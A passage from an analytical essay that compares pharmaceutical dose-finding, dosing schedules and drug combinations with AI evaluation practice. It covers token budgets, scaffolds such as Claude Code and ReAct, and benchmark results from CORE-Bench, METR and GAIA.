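*Pharmacological Monotherapy for Depressive Disorders* reports that in Phase II, 45 patients on 30 mg of zuranolone improved by 17.4 points on the standard Hamilton depression scale, compared with 10.5 points for 44 patients on placebo. Sage then tested the same dose in the Phase III trial MOUNTAIN, described in *Zuranolone in Major Depressive Disorder* (Clayton, Lasser and colleagues, 2023). The trial assigned 581 outpatients to 30 mg, 20 mg or placebo, with the 20 mg group included to help find the lowest dose that worked. By day 15, the average improvement was 12.5 points on 30 mg,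 11.5 on 20 mg and 11.1 on placebo. The 30 mg dose's 1.4-point advantage over placebo was not significant (p = 0.116), although its advantages on days 3, 8 and 12 had been.

The advantage over placebo had therefore shrunk from 6.9 points to 1.4 at the same dose. The placebo groups improved by similar amounts in the two trials, so the large change was in the patients on the drug, although Clayton and colleagues, most of whom worked for Sage, suggest that a strong placebo response may have contributed. Looser supervision may explain some of the drop. Phase II patients spent at least their first week as inpatients, whereas MOUNTAIN's patients took the pills at home, and about 9% of those on zuranolone had no measurable drug in their blood. The company also changed the entry rules twice during the trial, the second time after the first change had let in people with milder depression than it intended.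 Impressive results from small Phase II trials also commonly shrink in larger ones.

The next trial, WATERFALL, tested 50 mg against placebo in 534 patients with severe depression. *Zuranolone for the Treatment of Adults With Major Depressive Disorder* reports improvements of 14.1 points on 50 mg and 12.3 points on placebo. The p-value was 0.0141, according to the NHS's *Manufacturers report positive phase 3 data for zuranolone for major depressive disorder*.

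The advantage over placebo was 1.8 points at 50 mg in WATERFALL and 1.4 points at 30 mg in MOUNTAIN. MOUNTAIN's estimate had a standard error of 0.89, and WATERFALL's p-value implies one of about 0.73. The 0.4-point difference between the trials therefore has a standard error of about 1.15, nearly three times the difference itself. MOUNTAIN would have passed with a measured advantage of 1.8 points (p = 0.04), and WATERFALL would have narrowly failed with 1.4 (p = 0.06). Even if 30 mg worked as well as 50 mg, with a true advantage of 1.8 points, MOUNTAIN would have had only about a 52% chance of success. WATERFALL's larger groups alone could explain why it passed and MOUNTAIN failed.

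The patients also differed, because WATERFALL accepted only people who scored 24 or more on the Hamilton scale, according to BioSpace's *Pivotal Late-Stage Trial Shows Major Depressive Drug Significantly Reduces Symptoms*. Among MOUNTAIN's patients in that range, 30 mg beat placebo by 2.3 points, a larger difference than 50 mg produced in WATERFALL. The researchers chose that subgroup after the trial had failed, so the figure probably overstates the drug's effect, but it doesn't suggest that the higher dose works better.

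Sage Therapeutics' *FDA Approves ZURZUVAE™ (zuranolone), the First and Only Oral Treatment* (2023) reports that the FDA approved zuranolone for postpartum depression in August 2023. The agency refused to approve it for major depression, despite the higher dose. According to Alliance News (2023), the agency said in its letter that it had found no substantial evidence of effectiveness in major depression, and it asked for at least one more study.

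*Understanding the mechanism of action and clinical effects of neuroactive steroids* reports that in postpartum depression, 30 mg beat placebo by 4.2 points in one Phase III trial and 50 mg beat it by 4.0 points in another. If the trials are comparable, the two doses work about equally well, and the kind of depression matters much more than the dose.

### Doses that are too high

The Emax curve never turns downward because it describes only the drug's benefit. But toxicity can end a trial or lead so many patients to quit that the drug looks ineffective.

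The usual analysis counts all patients in their assigned group, including those who quit, so dropouts lower the average effect. In the trial from the table above, a dose of four times $ED_{50}$ delivers 80% of the drug's full effect. If 10% of patients quit and get no benefit, the average effect is 72% of the full effect and the power is about 65%. At nine times $ED_{50}$ the drug delivers 90%, but if 30% of patients quit, the average falls to 63% and the power to about 53%. The trial is therefore less likely to succeed at the higher dose, even though that dose works better for everyone who can tolerate it.

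Dropout from side effects does not seem to have mattered for zuranolone. In WATERFALL, 9 of 266 patients on the drug and 4 of 268 on placebo stopped treatment because of side effects. *Efficacy and safety of zuranolone in major depressive disorder*, which pooled seven trials, found more side effects with the drug but no significant difference in dropout.

A more serious case is rovalpituzumab tesirine, an antibody that carries a highly toxic substance into tumour cells. Mayawala and de Alwis (2022), in *Dose Finding in Oncology*, report that safety problems limited patients to a median of two doses, six weeks apart. They argue that so few doses would have exposed the tumour to little of the drug, making the dose both too high for the patient and too low to treat the tumour. In Phase III, patients on the drug had a 46% higher risk of death than those on standard care. The dosing explanation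 is plausible, but a drug with no useful dose could have produced the same results.

A drug can also succeed at a higher dose than necessary. The FDA approved sotorasib for a form of lung cancer at 960 mg a day and required its maker, Amgen, to compare that dose with 240 mg. Mayawala and de Alwis observe that companies are especially reluctant to pay for dose finding when an early result is strong enough to win approval without it.

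They also describe a misleading dose-response curve from early studies of pembrolizumab, an immune therapy made by Merck, where both of them work. Tumours shrank in 14% of melanoma patients on 2 mg per kilogram every three weeks, 33% on 10 mg per kilogram every three weeks and 56% on 10 mg per kilogram every two weeks. Patients in this comparison were not randomly assigned to doses. When later trials used random assignment, the higher doses had no advantage. A dose-response curve is trustworthy only if nothing but the dose differs between its points, and evaluators of AI models can arrange that much more easily than drug companies can.

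### How scores change with the token budget

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues published curves of this kind for AI models, produced with the protocol described in the opening section. Their main experiment used three successive releases from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4).

The researchers added earlier data from two hacking tests to the five sets of tasks in that experiment. In both tests, the models always learned whether they had succeeded. In one, ten models attempted 71 short challenges that involved finding a hidden string of text, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. In the other, The Last Ones, five models tried to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with up to 100 million tokens.

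For the five main sets, the table compares the top of the usual budget range with the largest budget in the study. The last column gives each gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
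| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

HealthBench gained only 0.3 points when its token budget grew more than 600-fold. SWE-Bench Pro gained the same amount, but its budget less than doubled, so the result gives little idea of what ten times as many tokens would do. TerminalBench's small gain came from only 37% more tokens, which would be a fast rate of improvement if it continued. The usual budgets for SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench are estimates, because the researchers had to convert published limits in turns or hours to tokens.

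The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is the least certain. It was measured on 12 tasks, so it is equivalent to 1.4 extra tasks, and the reported uncertainty of ±11.0 is almost as large as the gain. The tasks also come from the public part of the benchmark, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was measured on 100 questions, but it was 15.5 points with the feedback and 8.3 without it.

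Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. A budget that was enough for one generation can therefore be too small for the next. An evaluator who keeps the budget fixed to make scores comparable will increasingly understate what the newest models can do.

A smaller inference budget can also have an effect roughly like the loss of power in an underdosed trial. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if at least two of five attempts solve it. A model with a 40% chance of success on each attempt meets that standard about 66% of the time. If a smaller budget cuts the chance to 20%, the model meets it only 26% of the time, so evaluators will usually record the task as out of reach even though the model can sometimes do it.

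### Flat curves

To judge whether a model was still improving when its tokens ran out, the researchers measured the slope of the curve at the budget cap:

$$g_{cap} = \frac{y(cap) - y(cap/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here $y$ is the percentage of attempts that succeed within a given number of tokens. The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget, and dividing it by $\log_{10} 2$ (about 0.30) converts it to percentage points per tenfold increase. They treat a slope below 1 as weak remaining growth, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

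A few attempts can decide whether a curve meets this strict standard. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, each model made 500 attempts per feedback condition, so two late successes are enough to lift the slope above 1. On FrontierMath, which had 60 attempts, a single late success gives a slope of about 5.5. All six models exceeded the threshold on TerminalBench, and all ten did on the short hacking challenges. This shows that the models were still improving, but it doesn't show that much improvement was left.

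If scores followed the Emax curve, the total gain still available beyond the cap would equal the gain from the last doubling multiplied by $1 + 2\,ED_{50}/cap$, where $ED_{50}$ is now the number of tokens that gives half the maximum score. For a cap well above $ED_{50}$, the multiplier is close to 1, so a model that gained 0.3 points from its last doubling would gain at most about 0.3 more from any larger budget.

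But there is no good reason to expect token curves to have this shape. A drug's effect levels off when, for example, it has occupied nearly all of its targets in the body. A benchmark curve combines results on separate tasks, each of which needs some minimum number of tokens. A task that needs 50 million tokens adds nothing to a curve that stops at 10 million, so a curve that is flat up to that point could rise soon after it.

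A curve can also be flat for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models both levelled off. The researchers think the oldest, Sonnet 4.5, had reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

The protocol can also flatten a curve. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when a second model judged that at least three answers in a row were equivalent. Without feedback, this rule ended every HealthBench attempt, 98% of those on Humanity's Last Exam and 94% of those on FrontierMath. No model in that condition therefore used all 10 million tokens allowed on HealthBench, much as a patient who stops taking a drug after a few days doesn't get the full prescribed dose. The flat curve shows that models soon began to repeat themselves under these instructions, but not what they would have done with 10 million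 tokens if something had pushed them to try a new approach.

Splitting a fixed token budget across ten shorter attempts, instead of using it for one long attempt, raised the success rate from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. A task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

The HealthBench gain may be partly an artefact of grading. The model that graded the answers often disagreed substantially with stronger graders, in both directions. The researchers argue that such errors cancel out on average, but counting only the best of ten attempts favours errors that are too generous. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more secure, because the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check. It also rejected 22 of 184 correct answers, so even a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%.

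McFadyen and colleagues suggest that HealthBench scores may also have stayed flat because the questions depend on knowledge that more thinking can't supply. Their experiment can't separate this explanation from the effects of the protocol. Even so, a low score that persists at a large budget is better evidence of inability than a low score at a small one.

### Toxicity, cost and longer reasoning

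A drug company can't keep raising the dose until the dose-response curve is flat, because a high enough dose harms the people who take it. The limit on an AI evaluation's inference budget is mainly money. In the study's survey of earlier work, The Last Ones has a cost cap of about $80 and budgets of 10 to 100 million tokens. An evaluator who suspects the budget was too small can usually pay for a larger one.

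The evaluator also gets the whole curve from one set of runs. A model that solves a task after 3 million tokens would have failed with a limit of 2 million and succeeded with a limit of 4 million, provided it worked the same way under those limits. A patient in a parallel-group trial receives one dose, and their response doesn't show how they would have done on half that dose.

Still, more tokens can make performance worse, and the study's main curves could not have shown this. An attempt keeps its credit for a correct answer even if the model later changes that answer, so the curves can only rise or stay level, as the Emax curve does.

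When the researchers scored the attempts made without feedback more strictly, by first or last answer, they found such losses. The losses were largest on HealthBench, where models replaced good answers with worse ones. SWE-Bench Pro showed none, because models that found a correct repair kept it. The findings about larger budgets held under all three scoring rules, so the later mistakes did not cancel the gains. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best submitted answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

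There is some evidence of a peak in accuracy when a model reasons for longer before giving an answer, rather than making more attempts at one. McFadyen and colleagues limited each model call to 16,000 tokens of reasoning because the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam had reported that accuracy was highest at about that level. The larger budgets in the study allowed more calls, not longer reasoning within each one, so the results don't show what happens beyond the peak. McFadyen and colleagues also cite two 2025 papers as evidence that longer runs can lower performance: *Inverse scaling in test-time compute*, by Gema and colleagues, and *LLMs get lost in multi-turn conversation*, by Laban and colleagues.

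Reasoning for too long resembles a drug whose benefit declines at high doses more than one that poisons the patient, because it doesn't impair the model's next attempt and the evaluator can return to a shorter setting. A negative result at a very large budget could still be false if the model reached the right answer early and then abandoned it. To detect this, evaluators would need to keep the intermediate answers and report scores at several budgets.

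Many reports don't state even one token budget. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 published sources on how developers and others had run these benchmarks, and 42 of them gave no budget.

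## Schedule, combination and scaffold

Two patients who take the same daily amount of a drug can fare differently if one takes it all at once and the other takes it in three parts. Similarly, two runs of an AI model that use the same number of tokens can end differently if different software connects the model to its tools. When the problem is the schedule or the software, raising the daily amount or the number of tokens may do nothing or make the result worse.

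### Daptomycin: fewer, larger doses

Daptomycin is an antibiotic that kills bacteria by disrupting their membranes. Its first developer, Eli Lilly, gave five healthy volunteers 4 mg per kilogram of body weight every 12 hours. According to the FDA's review, *6 Review Medical Reviews Part 2*, two of the five had muscle pain and weakness after about eight days, and their levels of creatine phosphokinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle, rose rapidly. In one volunteer, the level peaked at roughly a hundred times the normal limit. Both recovered within days of stopping the drug, but Lilly suspended its trials, in 1991 according to the Cleveland Clinic.

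Muscle damage was one of two reasons for abandoning daptomycin. Researchers also believed that many infections would need higher doses than those already harming people, according to *Methods for administration of antibiotics*, a patent from the company that later revived the drug. On that evidence, no dose of daptomycin was both effective and safe.

Cubist Pharmaceuticals licensed it in the late 1990s and tested the timing of doses in dogs. Dogs on 25 mg/kg every eight hours had more muscle damage than dogs on 75 mg/kg once a day, despite the same daily total and a lower peak concentration in their blood. In a second study, giving 5 mg/kg every eight hours instead of once a day raised the muscle enzyme sharply but barely changed the peak. So neither the peak nor the total explained the damage. Cubist's researchers proposed that muscle fibres repair small injuries while the drug concentration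 is low, and that frequent doses leave too little time for repair. The effect on bacteria depends on the peak or the total exposure, so a longer gap between doses could spare the muscle without weakening the treatment.

A simple model shows how much the schedule alone can change. If the body removes half of the drug every $h$ hours, and a patient receives a dose $D$ every $\tau$ hours, the highest and lowest concentrations eventually settle at

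$$C_{peak} = \frac{D}{V} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - 2^{-\tau/h}}, \qquad C_{trough} = C_{peak} \cdot 2^{-\tau/h}$$

where $V$ is the volume in which the drug spreads. Suppose that $h$ is eight hours. Moving from 4 mg/kg twice a day to 8 mg/kg once a day raises the peak by almost half and cuts the trough by almost half, while the average concentration stays the same.

The first human evidence for the new schedule was weak. None of nine people on 6 mg/kg once a day had muscle problems, compared with two of Lilly's five, but chance would produce a split like that about one time in nine. The daily total was also lower, at 6 mg/kg instead of 8. Later work was more convincing. *Pharmacokinetics and Tolerability of Daptomycin at Doses up to 12 Milligrams* (Benvenuto, Benziger and colleagues, 2006) found no evidence of muscle toxicity in healthy volunteers given up to 12 mg/kg once a day, 50% more than the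 daily total that had injured Lilly's volunteers.

Bhavnani, Rubino and colleagues (2010), in *Daptomycin Exposure and the Probability of Elevations in the Creatine Phosphokinase Level*, looked for the same pattern in 108 patients with bloodstream infections, all on 6 mg/kg once a day. The enzyme rose in three of the six patients with the highest troughs and in three of the other 102. Peak concentration was not significantly associated with the rise. This would not prove much by itself, because there were only six cases and the researchers chose the trough cutoff from the same data, but it agrees with the dog studies.

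The FDA approved once-daily daptomycin for skin infections in September 2003, according to VHA Pharmacy Benefits Management's *National PBM Drug Monograph Daptomycin (Cubicin™)* (2004). *Daptomycin versus standard therapy for bacteremia and endocarditis caused by Staphylococcus aureus* (Fowler, Boucher and colleagues, 2006) then compared 6 mg/kg a day with standard antibiotics in more serious infections. Treatment succeeded in 44% of patients on daptomycin and 42% on standard therapy, which met the trial's criterion for being no worse.

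Lilly's other worry was justified. Severe infections often need 8 mg/kg or more, according to *Incidence and risk factors for musculoskeletal adverse effects associated with daptomycin*, and the once-daily schedule makes such doses possible. Daptomycin isn't an example of a failed Phase III trial, because Lilly gave up on it well before that stage. A company with only the twice-daily results could reasonably have concluded that the molecule was too toxic to use.

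### Gemtuzumab ozogamicin: smaller, more frequent doses

Gemtuzumab ozogamicin needed the opposite change. It is an antibody that carries a cell-killing toxin and binds to CD33, a protein on the surface of leukaemia cells. In 2000 the FDA granted it accelerated approval, conditional on a later confirmatory trial, for older patients whose acute myeloid leukaemia had returned. According to *Paradigm Shift in the Management of Acute Myeloid Leukemia*, these patients received 9 mg per square metre of body surface on days 1 and 15, and about 30% had a complete remission.

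The confirmatory Phase III trial added one dose of 6 mg/m² to chemotherapy. Survival did not improve, and *Antibody Therapies for Acute Myeloid Leukemia* reports a death rate during the first phase of treatment of 5.5% with the drug and 1.4% without it. The deaths involved veno-occlusive disease, in which small veins in the liver become blocked. *Antibody-drug conjugates combinations in cancer treatment* reports that Pfizer withdrew the drug from the US market in June 2010.

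Meanwhile a second Phase III trial, ALFA-0701, was testing 3 mg/m² on days 1, 4 and 7. Dividing the dose had been the mistake with daptomycin, but *Mechanisms of ADC Toxicity and Strategies to Increase ADC Tolerability* explains why it should reduce this drug's harm and keep its benefit: the toxicity follows peak concentration, while the benefit follows total exposure.

ALFA-0701 enrolled 280 newly diagnosed patients. After two years, 40.8% of those on gemtuzumab were alive without relapse or treatment failure, compared with 17.1% on chemotherapy alone, according to *New Drug Updates in Hematologic Malignancies*. Overall survival was 53.2% with gemtuzumab and 41.9% without it (p = 0.037). The survival advantage shrank with longer follow-up and was no longer statistically significant by the final analysis, but the advantage in event-free survival held. The FDA approved the drug again in 2017.

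The revived regimen gave more gemtuzumab in total than the failed one, although reviews often call it a lower dose. It used three injections of 3 mg/m², for a total of 9 mg/m², whereas the failed trial gave a single injection of 6 mg/m². Patients on gemtuzumab also received more of a companion drug, daunorubicin, in ALFA-0701 (60 mg/m² a day) than in the failed trial (45 mg/m² a day). The two trials therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the dose.

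One trial did randomly assign patients to one dose or two. *Fractionated vs single-dose gemtuzumab ozogamicin with determinants of benefit in older patients* reports deeper responses with the divided schedule and no additional toxicity. However, the divided schedule added a second 3 mg/m² injection to the first, so the total dose differed as well as the timing. In another trial, AML15, a single injection of 3 mg/m² improved survival in younger patients with favourable chromosomes. The evidence for keeping each injection small seems good, but the evidence that three are needed seems weaker.

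Regulators also drew different conclusions from the same history. Japan approved the original regimen of two 9 mg/m² doses in 2005 and has kept it for relapsed patients who can't have chemotherapy, according to *US FDA–accelerated approvals and subsequent withdrawals*.

### Xanomeline: a second drug to block the side effects

Xanomeline stimulates muscarinic receptors, which respond to the chemical messenger acetylcholine. In early trials in Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, it reduced psychotic symptoms without the movement problems and weight gain that existing antipsychotics cause. But the gut, sweat glands and other parts of the body also have muscarinic receptors. *Novel Compounds in the Treatment of Schizophrenia* lists nausea, vomiting, diarrhoea, sweating, excessive salivation and fainting among the effects that led many patients to drop out, and development for psychosis stopped.

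A different dosing schedule could not easily have separated xanomeline's benefit from its harm, because both come from the same action, occurring at the same time in different parts of the body. The solution was to add trospium, a drug for overactive bladder that blocks muscarinic receptors. Trospium does not cross from the blood into the brain, as *Pharmacological Treatment of Cognitive Impairment Associated With Schizophrenia* explains, so it should cancel xanomeline's effects on the gut without changing its effects on the brain.

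In a Phase II trial of xanomeline combined with trospium in 182 patients, 20% of those on the combination stopped treatment, compared with 21% on placebo. *Cross-diagnostic determinants of cognitive functioning* also reports that nobody fainted and that constipation and dry mouth were two of the most common complaints. Xanomeline alone causes the opposite effects, diarrhoea and salivation, so these complaints are good evidence that trospium was counteracting them, perhaps slightly too strongly.

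Two Phase III trials followed, each lasting five weeks and enrolling about 250 patients hospitalized with acute schizophrenia. *Beyond dopamine* reports that patients on the combination improved by 21.2 points on the standard symptom scale in the first trial and 20.6 in the second, compared with 11.6 and 12.2 on placebo. The FDA approved the combination in September 2024.

None of these trials had a group on xanomeline alone, so they do not measure how much trospium contributed. The case that trospium helped rests on the pharmacology, the change in side effects and the high dropout in the older trials. That evidence is fairly strong, since trospium has no plausible way to treat psychosis itself, and patients who tolerated xanomeline could already benefit from it.

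### Belantamab mafodotin

Belantamab mafodotin, a more recent cancer drug, has also been withdrawn and brought back, and its dose is still disputed. Made by GSK, it treats multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and like gemtuzumab it is an antibody attached to a toxin. GSK withdrew it from the US market after it failed in 2022 to outperform a standard regimen in a Phase III trial that tested it alone. Two later Phase III trials combined it with other myeloma drugs, and in both the combination delayed the cancer's progression substantially longer than the comparison treatment.

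It also damaged many patients' eyes. In July 2025 the FDA's outside advisers voted 5 to 3 against one combination and 7 to 1 against the other, judging that the benefits did not outweigh the risks at the proposed doses. They argued largely about whether GSK had done enough to find out if smaller or less frequent doses would work as well. That October the FDA approved one of the combinations for patients who had already had at least two other lines of treatment. The combination worked well enough to win approval, even though the best dose was still unsettled.

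### A scaffold that nearly doubled a score

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce published science. The agent receives a paper's code and data, and must install the software, run the analysis and answer questions about the results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares models on such tests, ran the hard version with its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, so that differences in score would reflect only the models.

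Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored 42% on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, and it scored 78%. The leaderboard's team checked his runs and described them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The leaderboard's run in Claude Code cost $87, less than the two runs that scored 42%, which cost $153 and $169.

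| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in tasks solved, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +16 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +8 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +6 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −4 |

Each score comes from a single run on 45 tasks, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Only the gain for Opus 4.5 is clearly larger than chance would produce. The loss for Opus 4.1 could easily be noise, so it is weak evidence that Claude Code harmed the older model, but better evidence that Claude Code did not help it nearly as much as it helped Opus 4.5.

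With CORE-Agent, the standard scaffold, the older Opus 4.1 outscored its successor. Someone who trusted that result would have thought the newer model was no better at this kind of work, and perhaps worse.

The leaderboard's team suggested two explanations but had not tested either. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or the detailed instructions in CORE-Agent, which helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. Sonnet 4 is weak evidence against the first explanation, because it is an earlier model that also did better in Claude Code, though by a margin that could be chance. The second would also explain why Opus 4.5 scored below Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent. One could test between them by removing the detailed instructions from CORE-Agent and running Opus 4.5 again.

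The scaffold accounts for the rise from 42% to 78%. Correcting the grading then raised the score to 95%. The benchmark's creators had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the range that those runs predicted. When all three runs gave the same number, the grader rejected answers for tiny rounding differences. Other questions had more than one valid interpretation, and one task had become impossible because its data was no longer online. Of the ten failures in Opus 4.5's run with Claude Code, eight were due to problems with the benchmark and two to mistakes by the agent.

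These faults had gone largely unnoticed when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to give a correct answer that the grader would reject. The team regraded Opus 4.5's answers from Claude Code by hand, so the 42% and 95% scores come from different grading methods. If the CORE-Agent run had also lost credit on all eight flawed questions, its corrected score would be about 61%, still 34 points below the score with Claude Code.

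### Scaffolds that made no difference

In February 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a comparison that contradicts the obvious conclusion from CORE-Bench, which is that evaluators should use the scaffold provided by the model's own developer.

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures task length by how long a skilled person takes. METR normally uses two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model acts, sees the result and acts again in a simple loop. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals to select the best. METR already had results for Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, and it added runs of Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, OpenAI's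 equivalent of Claude Code.

To test whether the differences were real, the researcher randomly resampled the results many times and recalculated the time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is almost a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it probably did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Opus 4.5 was limited to 8 million tokens in these runs, and its results with Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at that limit. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR also read transcripts from tasks on which the companies' scaffolds had done much worse than its own, and restored credit where the grading code had rejected correct answers over stray spaces or line breaks. This check could only raise the scores of Claude Code and Codex, so the finding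 that they had no advantage over METR's scaffold is more credible.

The transcripts suggest why the commercial scaffolds didn't do better. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, it used up most of a limited number of queries on a script that didn't print the answers. Developers built both products for programmers who check the work as it goes along, but METR's agents work alone.

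METR's result has its own limits. A tie in the redraws does not mean the true difference is tiny. METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version OpenAI adapted to its scaffold, though the researcher doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon. METR also thought extra instructions, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might moderately improve results with the commercial scaffolds.

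### Three scaffolds across five models

Both comparisons used finished products that differ in dozens of ways. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tried to vary the scaffold's structure while holding the model and the questions fixed. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts per question.

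The first scaffold was a ReAct loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that could send work back for revision. The third had the model write a complete plan without tools and then carry it out. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scaffolds for each model.

| Model | Gap at Level 1 | Gap at Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
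| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The Claude models followed that pattern on the easier questions. But on the harder ones Opus, the strongest of the three, scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater and 56% with ReAct, the largest gap in the study.

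People are likely to quote that 28-point gap, but it needs several qualifications. It excludes attempts that ended in a technical error when Anthropic's interface tried to fetch a web page. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points. Excluding them seems fairer to the model, but the errors occurred mostly with the two more structured scaffolds, and questions that depend on awkward web pages may have been harder than average. The exclusion could therefore inflate those scaffolds' scores relative to the others.

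The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a browser that moved from page to page, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore can't separate the effect of the loop's structure from the effect of its tools. Opus gained almost the same amount from both of the other scaffolds, which is consistent with the search tool producing most of the gain, but also with any kind of planning being helpful. If the search tool was responsible, changing the scaffold was more like adding a second drug that treats the disease than like adding trospium to xanomeline, which only removed an obstacle.

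The comparison between the two structured scaffolds is less confounded because they used identical tools. Writing the whole plan first gave Gemini its best result on the harder questions, 86%, compared with 75% for the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater. But it gave Haiku its worst result on the easier questions, 23%, clearly below both alternatives. So changing the structure can raise or lower scores even when the tools stay the same.

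Finally, Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. The original plan was to leave it on, but the costs were hard to predict. The setting was the same for every scaffold, so the comparison is still fair, but the gaps between scaffolds may be larger or smaller in normal use. A scaffold that makes a model plan before acting probably helps more when reasoning mode is off.

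### Fit between model, scaffold and task

Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on CORE-Bench when Claude Code replaced CORE-Agent, but had no measurable gain on METR's tasks when Claude Code replaced ReAct. The model was the same and the Claude Code scaffold nearly the same, which leaves the tasks and the replaced scaffolds to explain the difference. CORE-Bench consists of installing and running other people's code, which is close to what Claude Code is for, while METR's tasks are more varied and hasty work does badly on some of them. But CORE-Agent may have suited Opus 4.5 badly, in which case any decent scaffold would have raised the score and little of the gain would be specific to Claude Code. Running Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench with METR's ReAct loop would largely settle this.

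METR's preliminary results give some support to the second explanation. They suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR compared each commercial scaffold with the better of its own two for that model. A new scaffold improves results less when the old one already suits the model. The leaderboard, by contrast, compared Claude Code with a scaffold meant to serve every model equally.

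The best drug regimen likewise depends on the drug. Dividing the dose made gemtuzumab safer but would have made daptomycin more dangerous. Trospium helps because xanomeline's side effects arise outside the brain, and it would not help with a drug whose side effects arise inside it. There is therefore no useful general answer to whether divided doses or combinations are better, or whether elaborate scaffolds are better than simple ones.

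The analogy is weaker for choosing what to change. The people who revived these drugs had a specific explanation of what caused the harm and what caused the benefit, and they chose a schedule or companion drug to separate the two. Evaluators of AI models have no comparable explanation. The leaderboard's team could not explain its own result, and Starace found that the structured scaffolds recovered from errors more often on the harder questions but could not say why.

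Evaluators can make up for some of this by trying more options, since they can test them faster than drug developers can. Twelve years passed between the suspension of Lilly's trials and the approval of daptomycin, whereas the leaderboard's team took three days to validate Carlini's result. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold to see whether a score is fragile. The alternative should differ in its tools and instructions as well as its loop, because if both scaffolds lack a search tool, that can lower both scores and hide the problem.

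## Patient selection and the choice of model tested

A drug given at a good dose on a good schedule can still fail in a trial if most of the patients can't benefit from it. The trial measures the average effect over everyone enrolled, so a large effect in a few patients can look like a negligible effect in all of them. Something similar happens in AI research when a team tests a weak model and reports the result as a limit of AI in general.

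### Dilution

Suppose that a fraction $q$ of patients can respond to a drug, which improves each of them by $\delta$ and does nothing for the rest. The average effect is then

$$\Delta = q\,\delta + (1-q)\cdot 0 = q\,\delta$$

The number of patients a trial needs in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96 + 1.28)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome and the two numbers are those for a 5% test with 90% power. Replacing $\Delta$ with $q\,\delta$ multiplies $n$ by $1/q^2$. If the company plans the trial as though every patient will respond, the power falls as follows.

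| Share who can respond | Patients needed for 90% power | Power without extra patients |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1× | 90% |
| 75% | 1.8× | 68% |
| 50% | 4× | 37% |
| 25% | 16× | 13% |
| 10% | 100× | 5% |

The 37% also appeared in the section on dose, for a dose that delivers half of the full effect. The average effect is the same whether every patient gets half of the full effect or half of the patients get all of it, so a company can't tell from a failed trial whether to raise the dose or change the patients.

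If a test can identify the responders, the company can enrol only them. When a quarter of patients respond, it has to screen four times as many people as it enrols, which is far cheaper than enrolling sixteen times as many. Even a mediocre test helps. If a fifth of patients can respond, and the test correctly classifies 80% of responders and 80% of non-responders, half of those who test positive will be responders. The trial then needs 4 times as many patients as one that enrols only responders, instead of 25 times as many.

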